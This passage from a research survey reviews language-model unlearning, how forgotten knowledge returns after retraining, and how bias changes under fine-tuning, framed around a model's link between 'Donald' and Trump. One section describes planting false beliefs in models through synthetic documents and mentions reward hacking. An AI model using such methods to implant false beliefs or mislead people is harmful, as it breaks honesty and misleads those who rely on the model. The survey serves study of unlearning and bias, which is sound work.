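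Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, replaced the tags in the notes with names sampled by their US popularity. They continued pre-training RoBERTa and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa on the resulting notes, and trained comparison models on the notes with the tags left in. When they hid the name after "Dr." in one note, the large RoBERTa trained on invented names predicted "Jones", while the one trained on tags predicted an asterisk.

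They then fine-tuned the models to find private information in medical records. Training on invented names improved XLM-RoBERTa's results but slightly worsened the large RoBERTa's. However, the large RoBERTa did better with medical terms named after people. For example, it recognised "Gleason" as the name of a scoring system for prostate cancer, while the model trained on tags did not. Training on many invented surnames evidently hadn't led it to treat every surname as a person, though this is a single reported example.

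Landes and colleagues didn't test famous names, but their models would make such a test easy. By their counts, the notes contain more than 500,000 invented first names, so "Donald" should appear often without referring to anyone famous. A researcher could hide the word after "my best friend, Donald" and compare three versions of RoBERTa: the original, the one trained on tags and the one trained on invented names. Comparing the first two would show how medical text affects the link with "Trump", and comparing the last two would show the effect of adding names. If Lehman and colleagues' count applies here, though, few of the invented Donalds have a surname right after them, so RoBERTa might learn very little from the notes about what should replace "Trump".

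## Training a model to forget who a name refers to

Sentences about other people called Donald would weaken the name's link with Trump only indirectly. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) trained against such a link directly, though for a fictional character. They trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to continue passages from the Harry Potter novels as if it had never seen them. After about an hour of training on one graphics processor, its answers to their test prompts showed almost no sign of the books. Other researchers then found that the model could still answer trivia questions about Harry Potter, so it had apparently kept much of what it had learned about him.

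### Replacing Harry with Jon

Eldan and Russinovich found that the obvious way to make a model forget a text, training it on the text and penalising each correct prediction of the next word, worked badly. When Harry introduces himself with "My name is", the next word is "Harry", and penalising that prediction damages what the model has learned about introductions in general. When the next words should name Harry's two best friends, making "Ron" less likely just makes "Hermione" the top prediction.

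For each word in the books, they needed the word that a model unfamiliar with the books would have predicted instead. They estimated this word in three steps and trained on it in a fourth.

1. They trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the books. This copy brought up Harry Potter at the slightest opportunity, for example by continuing "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. A word that scored higher in the copy than in the original probably had something to do with the books.
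2. GPT-4 compiled a dictionary of about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the books, with an ordinary replacement for each. Harry became Jon, Hogwarts became Mystic Academy and Quidditch became Skyball. The original Llama 2 then predicted each next word in the altered text.
3. They combined the two sets of scores. If a word scored a in the altered text, and r when the further-trained copy read the original text, its generic score was a − 5 × max(0, r − a). The word with the highest generic score became the target.
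4. They trained the original Llama 2 on the books with the real names back in place, but corrected its predictions towards these targets instead of the words in the books.

The model therefore learns to continue "Harry Potter studies" roughly as it would continue "Jon studies". This is close to continued pre-training, except that the researchers replaced the actual next words the model would normally learn to predict. They used 2.1 million tokens from the novels and another million tokens of generated discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries.

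Most of the forgetting came from replacing the names. Without that step, the method had no effect on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends. Name replacement alone could suppress the model's knowledge of the books as thoroughly as the full method, but the model lost more of its general ability. This is useful for the Donald case because name replacement is the easiest part of the method to apply there.

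### What the model wrote afterwards

| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in which Harry returns to class and sees his best friends, whom the model has to name | Ron and Hermione | Sarah and Emily |
| Ron and Hermione went | to the Gryffindor common room | to the park to play some basketball |
| Harry Potter's two best friends are | Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger | a talking cat and a dragon |
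| Who is Harry Potter? | The main character of J.K. Rowling's novels | A British actor, writer and director |

The first prompt is the closest to a test of grounding. It gives only a common first name and a school, and the original model continued it as if this Harry were Harry Potter. After training, the model's continuation described an ordinary schoolboy. The same behavior would be desirable for a Donald who is somebody's best friend. The last prompt shows a drawback, because the full name should still lead to the famous Harry, but the trained model's continuation described a made-up actor.

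Eldan and Russinovich measured the overall change with 300 prompts and a "familiarity" score, which counts completions that reveal knowledge of the books. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.040 in the first 20 training steps, and to 0.007 by step 120. At step 20, though, "magic" was still the most likely word after "Harry Potter studies", at 21.9% compared with 22.4% before training. Its probability didn't reach zero until step 120. An average over many prompts can therefore improve greatly while a very strong individual link, such as Donald's, barely changes.

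Scores on seven general benchmarks fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. A few traces of the books remained. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model still listed Hogwarts but attributed it to a different series. Eldan and Russinovich published the model and invited others to look for more traces.

### Knowledge the prompts didn't reach

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) accepted the invitation to test the model. Its familiarity score was 77% lower than the original Llama 2's, a large drop, though smaller than the one Eldan and Russinovich had reported. However, a model can score highly only by writing words peculiar to Harry Potter, which the training had taught this model to avoid.

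Lynch and colleagues also tested the models on 1,239 trivia questions. Most of the gap between the retrained model and the original disappeared when they only had to choose between two answers, and the retrained model did better than the original when they had to write a short answer. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states identified the right answers to the easy questions equally well for both. The training evidently changed how the model continued stories much more than how it answered trivia questions.

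The evidence on other languages is mixed. In Spanish and Russian, the retrained model was less familiar with the books than the original, although the original also did poorly. But *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian readily produced correct facts about the main characters.

Lynch and colleagues found that the training had also reduced the model's familiarity with four of the five related subjects they tested, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. The equivalent for Trump would be losing some knowledge of American politics.

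The same gap between names and knowledge appears with a real celebrity. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) trained two small open models to forget Elon Musk, using three methods that penalise correct answers. The test questions never named him. One described the Hyperloop, a transport concept he promoted, and the model had to identify Neuralink as a company co-founded by the same person. Maharjan and Liu kept only questions that the models had answered correctly before the training.

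The clearest evidence of hidden knowledge comes from Qwen3-8B after negative preference optimization. Its score on direct questions about Musk fell from 0.311 to 0.112, but it still correctly answered 64.9% of the questions that didn't name him, and its written reasoning named him for 92.2% of those questions. The other two methods hardly lowered Qwen's direct score, so their results are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge. Llama-3-8B named Musk much less often, but it also got at least 48% of the comparable questions about other people wrong. None of the methods cleanly removed Musk from either model.

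### How quickly the knowledge returns

Retraining is a harder test than prompting because it can restore knowledge that no prompt can recover. Lynch and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter model on either 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about 1% and 10% of the series. The larger set brought the model's familiarity score close to the original model's. However, the excerpts contain many of the names used to measure familiarity, so the model may have learned some of them anew.

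Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way round this. They collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century, and split them into five groups of 157. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five, retrained it on four groups (628 facts), and tested it on the fifth. Retraining couldn't have taught the model the facts in the fifth group, so any that came back must have been in the model all along. They then computed

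recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts learned in pre-training, the rate was at least 88% with every method tested that left the model's other abilities largely intact. Lucky guesses on the multiple-choice questions inflate the rate a little, but most of the knowledge was clearly still in the model.

One of those methods trained the model on wrong answers, which is the simplest way to overwrite a fact. It lowered accuracy less than the other methods did, and the right answers still came back. Training on a corpus that only contains different information about a name may therefore leave the model's old association intact.

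But for made-up birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning, two of the three methods, including training on wrong answers, had recovery rates below 35%. Models learn about Trump throughout pre-training, so an experiment that teaches a model a link by fine-tuning and then removes it would probably make the link between "Donald" and Trump look easier to remove than it is.

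Failing on every prompt doesn't guarantee that a model has forgotten, either. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning lowered the score of a small model, Yi-6B, from 78.90 to 0.00 on the task it was supposed to forget. Several kinds of prompting failed to raise the score, but retraining restored it to 78.21.

How fast knowledge returns depends on the unlearning method and the retraining text. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that knowledge returned under every method it tested after enough passes over the data, but that retraining on the forgotten examples restored it far more effectively than retraining on indirect substitutes. The best counterexample is in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025). After retraining on two of five forgotten topics, the model correctly answered only 3 of 60 questions on the other three after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Some unlearning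 is evidently harder to reverse than what Deeb and Roger saw, though a little knowledge still returned.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) adds that unlearning methods that lower the probability of the forgotten text generally hold up better when the model is later trained on the forgotten subject, while methods that scramble the model's internal states hold up better when it is later trained on something else. For a model that had unlearned Trump, training on almost any recent news would count as training on the forgotten subject.

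### Overwriting facts with invented documents

Training a model on wrong answers is a crude way to overwrite a fact. A more recent method trains it on a large body of text that supports the new version. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) call this synthetic document finetuning in *Believe It or Not*, though it is a form of continued pre-training.

For each false fact, the researchers first wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then produced news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents from that world. The researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each invented document began with a special tag. Without the tag and the web pages, the model kept mentioning the new fact in answers to unrelated questions. A corpus about bakers and plumbers called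 Donald might have a similar side effect.

The 24 false facts ranged from plausible to absurd. One, about a named person, was that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. Another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply each had taken hold in three ways:

- whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning a false baking temperature;
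- whether it stuck to the fact when told to reason from first principles, or when a second model argued against it for four turns;
- whether its internal states for the fact resembled those for true statements.

The plausible facts did well on all three tests. In the strictest version of the third, the researchers planted 20 false facts in a smaller model and searched its internal states for any simple difference between these and true statements. They found none for the invented events dated after the model's training data ended, or for three of the five dated earlier. Absurd facts held up less well. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

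It is plausible that someone named Donald runs a bakery, so this is the most encouraging evidence that new documents can change a model deeply. But the old knowledge may remain. After Qwen3-32B was trained on documents that gave 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes, its reasoning included the fact that 350°F was common advice, but it still recommended 450°F.

The method also depends on all the documents being consistent, which a corpus about many Donalds could not be. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes overwriting a person's biography with 500 passages based on a single invented one. The invented details had to agree; for example, a birthplace in Beijing went with China as the country. Even a small share of conflicting passages could weaken the unlearning.

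Attitudes may be harder to overwrite than facts, and the worry about Donald is partly about attitudes. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training the same 70-billion-parameter Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. This training was meant to stop the model from misbehaving more widely once it learned to reward hack, but it failed to do so.

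Stating the new facts in the prompt takes less compute than training on them, but the model holds to them less firmly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to fix this by training models to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned the facts under pressure more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. The warning that Wang and Song added to their prompts might also fail if a user argued with it, although they didn't test that.

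### Why suppression, overwriting and erasure look alike

Suppose some training lowers the probability of "Trump" in the best-friend sentence from GPT2-XL's 34.1% to 1%. If p is that probability, s the model's score for "Trump", and r the combined score of all the other words, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s − r.

The left side has to fall from −0.66 to −4.60, so the training must reduce s − r by about 3.9. It can do so in at least three ways. Suppression lowers s late in the computation, while earlier stages still connect Donald with Trump. Overwriting raises r by making other continuations more likely, and may leave s unchanged. Erasure removes whatever in the model produced the high s. The prompt gives 1% in all three cases, so we can't tell from that result which one occurred.

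Other tests can distinguish whether training suppressed, overwrote or erased a link. A suppressed link tends to reappear in a different kind of text, or after a little retraining on other names. If a link was overwritten, the old answer may still appear alongside the new one, as 350°F did in Qwen's reasoning. If training had erased the link between Donald and Trump, the model would relearn it as slowly as it would learn about someone unfamiliar. By these standards, the Harry Potter training mostly suppressed the links.

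Unlearning usually seems to suppress information in a model without erasing it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined models' internal layers after unlearning and found that most approximate methods had only suppressed the information, even where the outputs suggested success. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, treats suppression as the more practical aim, because complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee and may harm the model.

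### Keeping the famous Donald

The Harry Potter method can also work on real people. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, used a version of it to make Llama 2 forget up to 100 people with Wikipedia pages, such as the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. They used 20 replacement names instead of one, averaged the model's predictions over the 20 altered texts, and trained the model towards the average. The 20 names belonged to people with different birthplaces and careers, so the average favoured no particular answer. The model responded to more than 90% of the questions about the forgotten people by indicating that the information was unavailable. It made up facts more often when the method used a single replacement name.

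Disagreement between texts makes it harder to plant one false biography, but it helps when the aim is for the model to associate no biography with the name. This suggests that training on a corpus with many different Donalds could work.

The average also suggests what a model should do with a first name. Ideally, it would weigh up everyone the name could refer to:

p(next word | text) = Σ p(bearer | text) × p(next word | text, bearer),

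summed over all the people called Donald. Liu and colleagues gave their 20 stand-ins equal weight in every text and the real person none. For Donald, the weights have to change with the text. Trump should get nearly all the weight after a mention of CNN, and hardly any after "my best friend". Unlearning would set his weight to zero everywhere, so a model that had unlearned him perfectly would get the news sentence wrong.

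Liu and colleagues left out celebrities and former US presidents because knowledge about them is so closely tied to other knowledge that removing it would damage the model. Trump belongs to both groups. Reducing name bias avoids much of this difficulty, since the model can keep the facts about him and only the link from a bare "Donald" to Trump has to depend more on context. For the same reason, part of what Maharjan and Liu count as failure would be welcome here, because a model that no longer treats a stranger called Donald as Trump should still identify Trump from a description.

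Unlearning methods also choose their training text in a way that doesn't suit first names. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the text to forget as every document that contains the target's name. For "Donald", that would include documents about other Donalds, which are the ones a developer most wants the model to learn from.

According to Liu and colleagues, the original Harry Potter method skipped the words inside a name during training, so nothing directly taught the model to stop following "Harry" with "Potter". Shwartz and colleagues used this kind of prediction to measure grounding. When Liu and colleagues adapted the method to fictitious authors, they addressed the problem by using the model's prediction after a different first name as the target for the surname.

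The same method could work for Donald. In sentences about private life, a developer could train the model to continue "my best friend, Donald" as it already continues "my best friend, Kenneth", while leaving its predictions in news reports unchanged. None of these studies tried this. The model would still need the link with Trump for the news, so if a little retraining revealed that link, it would matter only if "Trump" also came back in the sentences about private life.

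## Whether the change survives fine-tuning for a task

A developer who has weakened the link between "Donald" and Trump will usually train the model again for a particular task, such as screening CVs or following instructions. This fine-tuning could undo the improvement, or teach the model the bias again if the new examples contain it. The modest gains from entity masking and from RACE survived one round of fine-tuning, but neither experiment measured the bias beforehand, so they don't show how much of the gain was lost.

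Other researchers have measured bias both before and after fine-tuning, mostly bias about gender, nationality and other groups. Most of their results fit one pattern, even though they seem to contradict each other. Fine-tuning tends to override an earlier change when the fine-tuning examples teach the biased association, and to leave the change in place when the examples contain little evidence for or against that association.

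### Removing bias before fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the bias transfer hypothesis, the theory that the social biases a model learns in pre-training carry over into harmful behaviour on its final task. If the hypothesis is right, reducing bias before fine-tuning ("upstream") should also reduce it in the fine-tuned classifier ("downstream").

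They fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks. The first was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The researchers compared how often the classifier recognised, say, surgeons whose original biographies used "she" and surgeons whose biographies used "he". The second task was to label just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not. They measured how often the classifier flagged harmless comments as toxic when they contained any of 50 words for groups of people, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

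To measure upstream bias, they checked which pronoun RoBERTa preferred in sentences such as "___ is a surgeon", and how negative its words were when it described a person from each group. They then changed the model before fine-tuning in three ways:

- they replaced its internal numbers with random ones, which amounts to no pre-training at all;
- they added random noise to the numbers that represent each word;
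- they applied SentDebias, a method that finds the directions in a model's internal numbers that separate gendered words and subtracts them.

None of these involved further training on raw text, so the experiment is evidence about whether upstream bias matters but does not test continued pre-training.

The changes made little difference to bias on the biographies task. Even with SentDebias at 50 times its normal strength, the pattern of bias across the 28 occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the original pattern. The classifier still recognised male surgeons at 1.3 times the rate for female surgeons. The model with no pre-training had an accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 86.3% for ordinary RoBERTa, and showed almost the same pattern of bias, with a correlation of 0.93. It had learned only from the biographies, so they must be enough to produce the bias on their own.

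On the comments, adding noise or skipping pre-training modestly reduced the median bias but didn't shrink the largest biases, such as the one against "gay". The model without pre-training was also much less accurate (67.4% compared with 94.3%), so its errors are a poor guide to those of a usable classifier.

### How much the fine-tuning data explain

To compare the two possible sources of bias, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression. For the biographies it was

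log(recognition rate for women / recognition rate for men) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of women,

with adjustments for the test sentence and the version of the model. The share of women is the proportion of an occupation's biographies that used "she". For the comments, they predicted the rate of false alarms from the negativity of RoBERTa's descriptions and the share of a word's mentions that were toxic.

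| Task and model | Upstream bias (β₁) | Fine-tuning data (β₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, unmodified RoBERTa | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Biographies, all pre-trained versions | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Comments, unmodified RoBERTa | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Comments, all pre-trained versions | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Across all pre-trained versions, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of women in the fine-tuning data was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of recognition rates. A fall of 0.3 in upstream bias, about what SentDebias achieved for nurses, was associated with a rise of only 0.5%. The fine-tuning data clearly matter more here, but the regression is less precise than it looks because it counts each of the 28 occupations five times, once per test sentence.

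For the comments, the fine-tuning data explain less than Steed and colleagues suggest. In unmodified RoBERTa, the coefficient on upstream bias was 0.57 before the regression controlled for the comments' own bias and 0.59 after. It should have dropped if upstream bias only seemed to matter because the pre-training text and the comments share the same prejudices.

If the fine-tuning data are the main problem, changing them should help. Steed and colleagues balanced the biographies by discarding some from the majority gender in each occupation, but the pattern of bias hardly changed (its correlation with the original was 0.94). They suggest this is because balancing changes the number of biographies of each gender but not the wording around the people in them. They also tried removing mentions of the group words from the comments. The table shows how closely the resulting pattern of bias matched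 the ordinary classifier's, with 1 being a perfect match.

| | Group words left in | All mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
| With pre-training | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Without pre-training | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern disappeared only when the researchers removed both the bias from pre-training and the mentions of the groups in the fine-tuning comments. Bias from pre-training maintained nearly all of the pattern when the comments never mentioned the groups, and the original comments recreated much of it in a model without pre-training. Removing bias from pre-training can therefore work and still have no visible effect after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning data reintroduce the same bias.

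A CV-screening model would probably be closer to the case at the top right. Few training CVs would belong to people called Donald, so fine-tuning would do little to change what the model had learned about the name in pre-training. The old bias would therefore be likely to survive, and so would a successful correction. The exception would be a dataset in which recruiters had marked down applicants called Donald.

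### From a name to an invented nationality

The clearest study of names in a finished system is *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* by Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They took the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies, replaced each person's name with that of someone from another country, left everything else unchanged, and had a model summarise the result. One paragraph described Antoine Richard, a French sprinter who won the national 100 metres title five times. When the name was changed to Naoki Tsukahara, the model produced a summary in which he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The paragraph still described him as an athlete from France and didn't mention his parents or birthplace.

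The researchers counted how often a summary gave the nationality associated with the new name. They tested BART and PEGASUS, both fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of news articles with very short summaries. They also fine-tuned BART in two ways that change less of the model. One trains small added layers, called adapters, and leaves the original weights alone, and the other changes only the last layer. The percentages below are grouped by where the new name came from. ROUGE-L measures how closely a model's summaries of ordinary news match human ones.

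| Model | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, full fine-tuning | 2.83% | 13.08% | 27.10% | 3.66% | 36.38 |
| BART, adapters | 2.06% | 8.14% | 12.76% | 1.37% | 35.11 |
| BART, last layer only | 0.71% | 3.04% | 11.58% | 1.03% | 32.63 |
| PEGASUS, full fine-tuning | 0.62% | 1.37% | 4.57% | 1.60% | 38.33 |

PEGASUS made far fewer of these errors, probably because it copied more. Its summaries reproduced runs of about eight words from the article on average, compared with two for BART. Copying a phrase such as "from France" from the article removes the need to guess the country.

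The models tended to invent nationalities more often for names they had already associated with the right country before fine-tuning. When given a name and asked to complete "is a citizen of", BART picked the right country for 71.2% of the Asian names but only 14.3% of those from the Americas. Across countries, the accuracy of these guesses had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the rate of invented nationalities, in both BART and PEGASUS. BART made fewer errors when fine-tuned on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or from the New York Times, but the correlations were higher, at 0.91 and 0.94.

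Fine-tuning thus seems to determine how often a model adds facts that aren't in the article, while pre-training determines which facts it adds. XSum's summaries are known to contain unsupported details, so training on them may teach a model to make things up. Ladhak and colleagues found correlations that make it plausible that weakening an association in the pre-trained model would reduce the errors, but they didn't test this.

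The surrounding text also mattered. BART identified people with Vietnamese names as Vietnamese in 66% of the altered biographies of Japanese people, but in only 18% of those of British people. A test that uses only one kind of text could therefore badly misjudge how often a name causes such errors.

This bias is mostly about groups of names, not famous people who have them. With names that didn't come from Wikipedia, BART still invented the nationality for 32% of the Vietnamese names and 26% of the Chinese ones, compared with 4% of the German and 2% of the French. The equivalent error for fame would be a summary that wrongly linked a baker called Donald to the White House. The same method could test for this by changing only the first name in articles about ordinary people.

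### Making the summariser ignore the name

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, tried to reduce the same errors during fine-tuning. Their method deliberately disturbs the model's internal representation of the article and trains it to produce the correct summary anyway. If e is that representation and L is the loss, the disturbed version is

e′ = e + ε × sign(∂L/∂e).

The derivative shows which small changes would make the summary worse, and ε sets how large they are. A model that must handle the worst small change should depend less on any single detail, including a name. The method doesn't need a list of names or information about nationality.

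In BART, it cut the overall rate of invented nationalities from 5.61% to 1.76%, and the rate for Asian names from 13.41% to 4.42%. Adding paraphrased articles to the training data, made by translating them into German and back, lowered the overall rate only to 3.96%. However, ROUGE-1, another measure of summary quality, dropped from 43.45 to 40.02. Asian names still caused the most errors, and for a few pairs of countries the rate rose slightly.

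In the instruction-tuned Flan-T5, AdvSumm barely changed the overall rate, which went from 0.76% to 0.72%, and summary quality fell by about two points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had already helped the model avoid biases from pre-training. Flan-T5 also differs from BART in its pre-training, and it may copy more, as PEGASUS did.

The sizes of these effects are hard to estimate. Ladhak and colleagues found an overall rate of 12.87% for BART fine-tuned on XSum, more than twice Gupta and colleagues' baseline of 5.61%. The gap between these two apparently similar models is larger than the improvement from AdvSumm, so ordinary choices about training and text generation can matter as much as a method designed to reduce bias. Gupta and colleagues also didn't check whether the model still linked names with nationalities internally.

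### Improvements that lasted

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained RoBERTa on one labelled dataset with a method that reduces bias, discarded the part that produced the answers, and fine-tuned the rest on a second dataset without using that method. This is a kind of intermediate-task training, so it resembles the RACE experiment more than continued pre-training.

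The hate speech experiments used posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The first stage penalised the model whenever removing a word such as "Muslim" changed its prediction much. The researchers then used about 77,000 template sentences to measure how unevenly the final classifier raised false alarms for different groups, where a lower score is better.

| First dataset, then second | Second dataset only | First stage without mitigation | First stage with mitigation | Mitigation in final fine-tuning |
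|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, then other Gab posts | 21.50 | 17.67 | 10.02 | 4.82 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 20.01 | 14.00 | 12.23 | 4.20 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 11.51 | 8.26 | 6.86 | 3.80 |

Bias fell in all three cases, but the column without mitigation shows that much of the fall came from the extra labelled training. Mitigation accounted for about two thirds of the improvement when both stages used Gab, but less than a third when the datasets differed, where its effect was within the variation between training runs. These figures make it more plausible that other labelled training could have reduced name-swap flips as much as RACE did.

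Other tests had mixed results. In a test on tweets in African American English, all of which the researchers counted as non-toxic, a toxicity classifier correctly left 78.8% alone. That share rose to 81.2% when the first stage of training used a method that hides dialect from the classifier, but only to 79.0% when the first stage had no mitigation. Training a model to identify occupations before training it to work out whom a pronoun refers to widened its gap between stereotypical and unstereotypical sentences from 8.04 to 10.54 points. With mitigation in the first stage, the gap was still 9.27 points. Training one model against three kinds of bias was unstable. With one combination of methods, five of six runs produced a useless pronoun model.

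Mitigating bias during the final fine-tuning worked best for hate speech, as the last column shows. Jin and colleagues see upstream mitigation as a convenience rather than a guarantee, for people who can't mitigate bias during fine-tuning themselves, perhaps because they lack data on the affected groups.

### Continued pre-training followed by fine-tuning

Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) came closest to testing the report's main question in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*. They continued pre-training the large version of BERT on Wikipedia for 100,000 steps with more dropout, then fine-tuned it. They also pre-trained another BERT from scratch on text that included gender-swapped copies of sentences.

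In one of their tests, a model rates how similar "A nurse is walking" is to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking". Another uses the same collection of online biographies as Steed and colleagues, but with the gendered words left in. The scores below measure how strongly the models' answers followed the real share of women in each occupation, with zero meaning no relationship.

| Test after fine-tuning | Ordinary BERT | More dropout | Swapped text |
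|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The improvement survived fine-tuning on sentence similarity but didn't appear on the biographies. Webster and colleagues tracked the similarity scores and found that fine-tuning brought gender associations back, but less so in the two modified models, which they describe as resistant to relearning the bias. However, the benefit of swapped text varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

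They also continued pre-training the large BERT with names swapped, which is more directly relevant to Donald. They swapped only names beginning with A to M, then tested names from both halves of the alphabet. For each half, they counted how many of the words the model used to fill blanks in sentences about people depended significantly on the name's gender.

| Names tested | Before | Same-gender replacements | Random replacements |
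|---|---|---|---|
| A to M | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| N to Z | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

With random replacements, the effect fell by more than two thirds for the names in the training swaps but only by a fifth for the others, so most of the benefit didn't spread to names that the swaps had left alone. This is one of the few direct results on whether such training generalises, and it suggests that a corpus about ordinary people called Donald would do little to reduce bias for the name Hillary. Generalising is probably easier for gender, because many names share the same gender association, while each famous person's name has its own associations. Webster and colleagues didn't fine-tune the name-swapped models, so it's unknown whether even the gains for the A to M names would have lasted.

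Freezing part of the model during fine-tuning is evidently not a reliable way to protect an improvement. Webster and colleagues reduced the bias further by freezing more than 16 of the 24 layers in the high-dropout model, but lost some accuracy. Jin and colleagues froze everything below the final classifier, which lowered the bias score from 12.23 to 7.82 when the model moved from Stormfront to Gab but raised it from 6.86 to 8.24 when the model moved from Gab to Stormfront.

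### Why the results differ

Three of these studies used the same biographies, and all three found that changes made before fine-tuning had little effect on the gap between men and women. The third, *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023), took models already treated with one of three methods of reducing gender bias and fine-tuned them to classify biographies and toxic comments. One of the models was the BERT that Webster and colleagues had trained on swapped text. After fine-tuning, its gap in recognition rates between men and women was 0.132, compared with 0.135 for ordinary BERT, even though one test before fine-tuning had put its bias at less than a third of ordinary BERT's.

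The difference between the tasks explains part of the disagreement. Each biography is labeled with the person's real occupation, so training on the biographies rewards a classifier for using any clue that correlates with occupation, including clues to gender. The sentence similarity data don't reward gender stereotypes as directly, so a change made in pre-training is more likely to survive fine-tuning on them.

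The choice of measure also matters. Besides the gap between groups, Tokpo and colleagues measured how much a classifier's prediction changed when they swapped the gendered words in a biography, which is close to a name-swap test. They then fine-tuned on the biographies plus swapped copies, in which they also swapped first names.

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning data | Gap between groups | Change after a swap |
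|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Swapped text | Original | 0.132 | 0.047 |
| Ordinary | With swapped copies | 0.122 | 0.008 |
| Swapped text | With swapped copies | 0.116 | 0.007 |

Adding the swapped copies to the fine-tuning data cut the change after a swap by more than four fifths, but cut the gap between groups by only a tenth. Men's and women's biographies differ in more than pronouns and names, so a classifier can ignore those words and still do better for one group. This may also be why Steed and colleagues found that balancing the biographies had so little effect. Balancing discards some biographies and leaves the rest unchanged, while adding swapped copies trains the model to predict the same occupation for the same life story, whatever the person's gender.

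An applicant called Donald would complain that the same CV would do better with another name, so the relevant measure is how much the classifier's output changes when the name is swapped. These figures suggest that someone training a CV classifier could remove most of that change by adding copies of the CVs with other first names, and that correcting the pre-trained model as well would help little more. The experiment covered gender, not fame, but the method would be the same for fame. People who use a finished model through prompts can't apply this method.

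Upstream methods also differ in whether they reduce bias or only hide it from a particular test. Tokpo and colleagues argue that the pronoun test Steed and colleagues used is a poor match for SentDebias, because the method removes gender from the pronouns the test compares but leaves the model's inner layers unchanged. In their experiments, SentDebias lowered BERT's score on a similar test from 1.30 to 0.51 but didn't improve its score on another common test. In 76% of cases, down from 78%, a simple classifier could still predict from BERT's internal representations which gender a stereotyped word such as "nurse" was associated with. The method's failure to remove much bias may partly explain why trying to remove upstream bias hardly affected the biographies task.

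### Prompts and instruction tuning

All of this evidence comes from 2018 to 2022 models that had to be fine-tuned for each task. People now mostly prompt instruction-tuned models, which leaves the weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to bias when models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon families are prompted.

The study used 3,160 sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was late". The bias score is the absolute difference between how often a model chooses an occupation when the pronoun is "he" and when it is "she", averaged over occupations. The study measured it first from the probabilities the model gave to each occupation as a continuation, and then from the model's answers to a multiple-choice question. The two sets of scores had a correlation of at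 least 0.94 in every model, so the stereotypes stayed with the same occupations.

Instruction tuning changed little. The average bias fell from 40.87% to 34.06% in Mistral 7B and from 30.93% to 29.46% in Falcon 40B. The correlation between the versions before and after tuning was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon.

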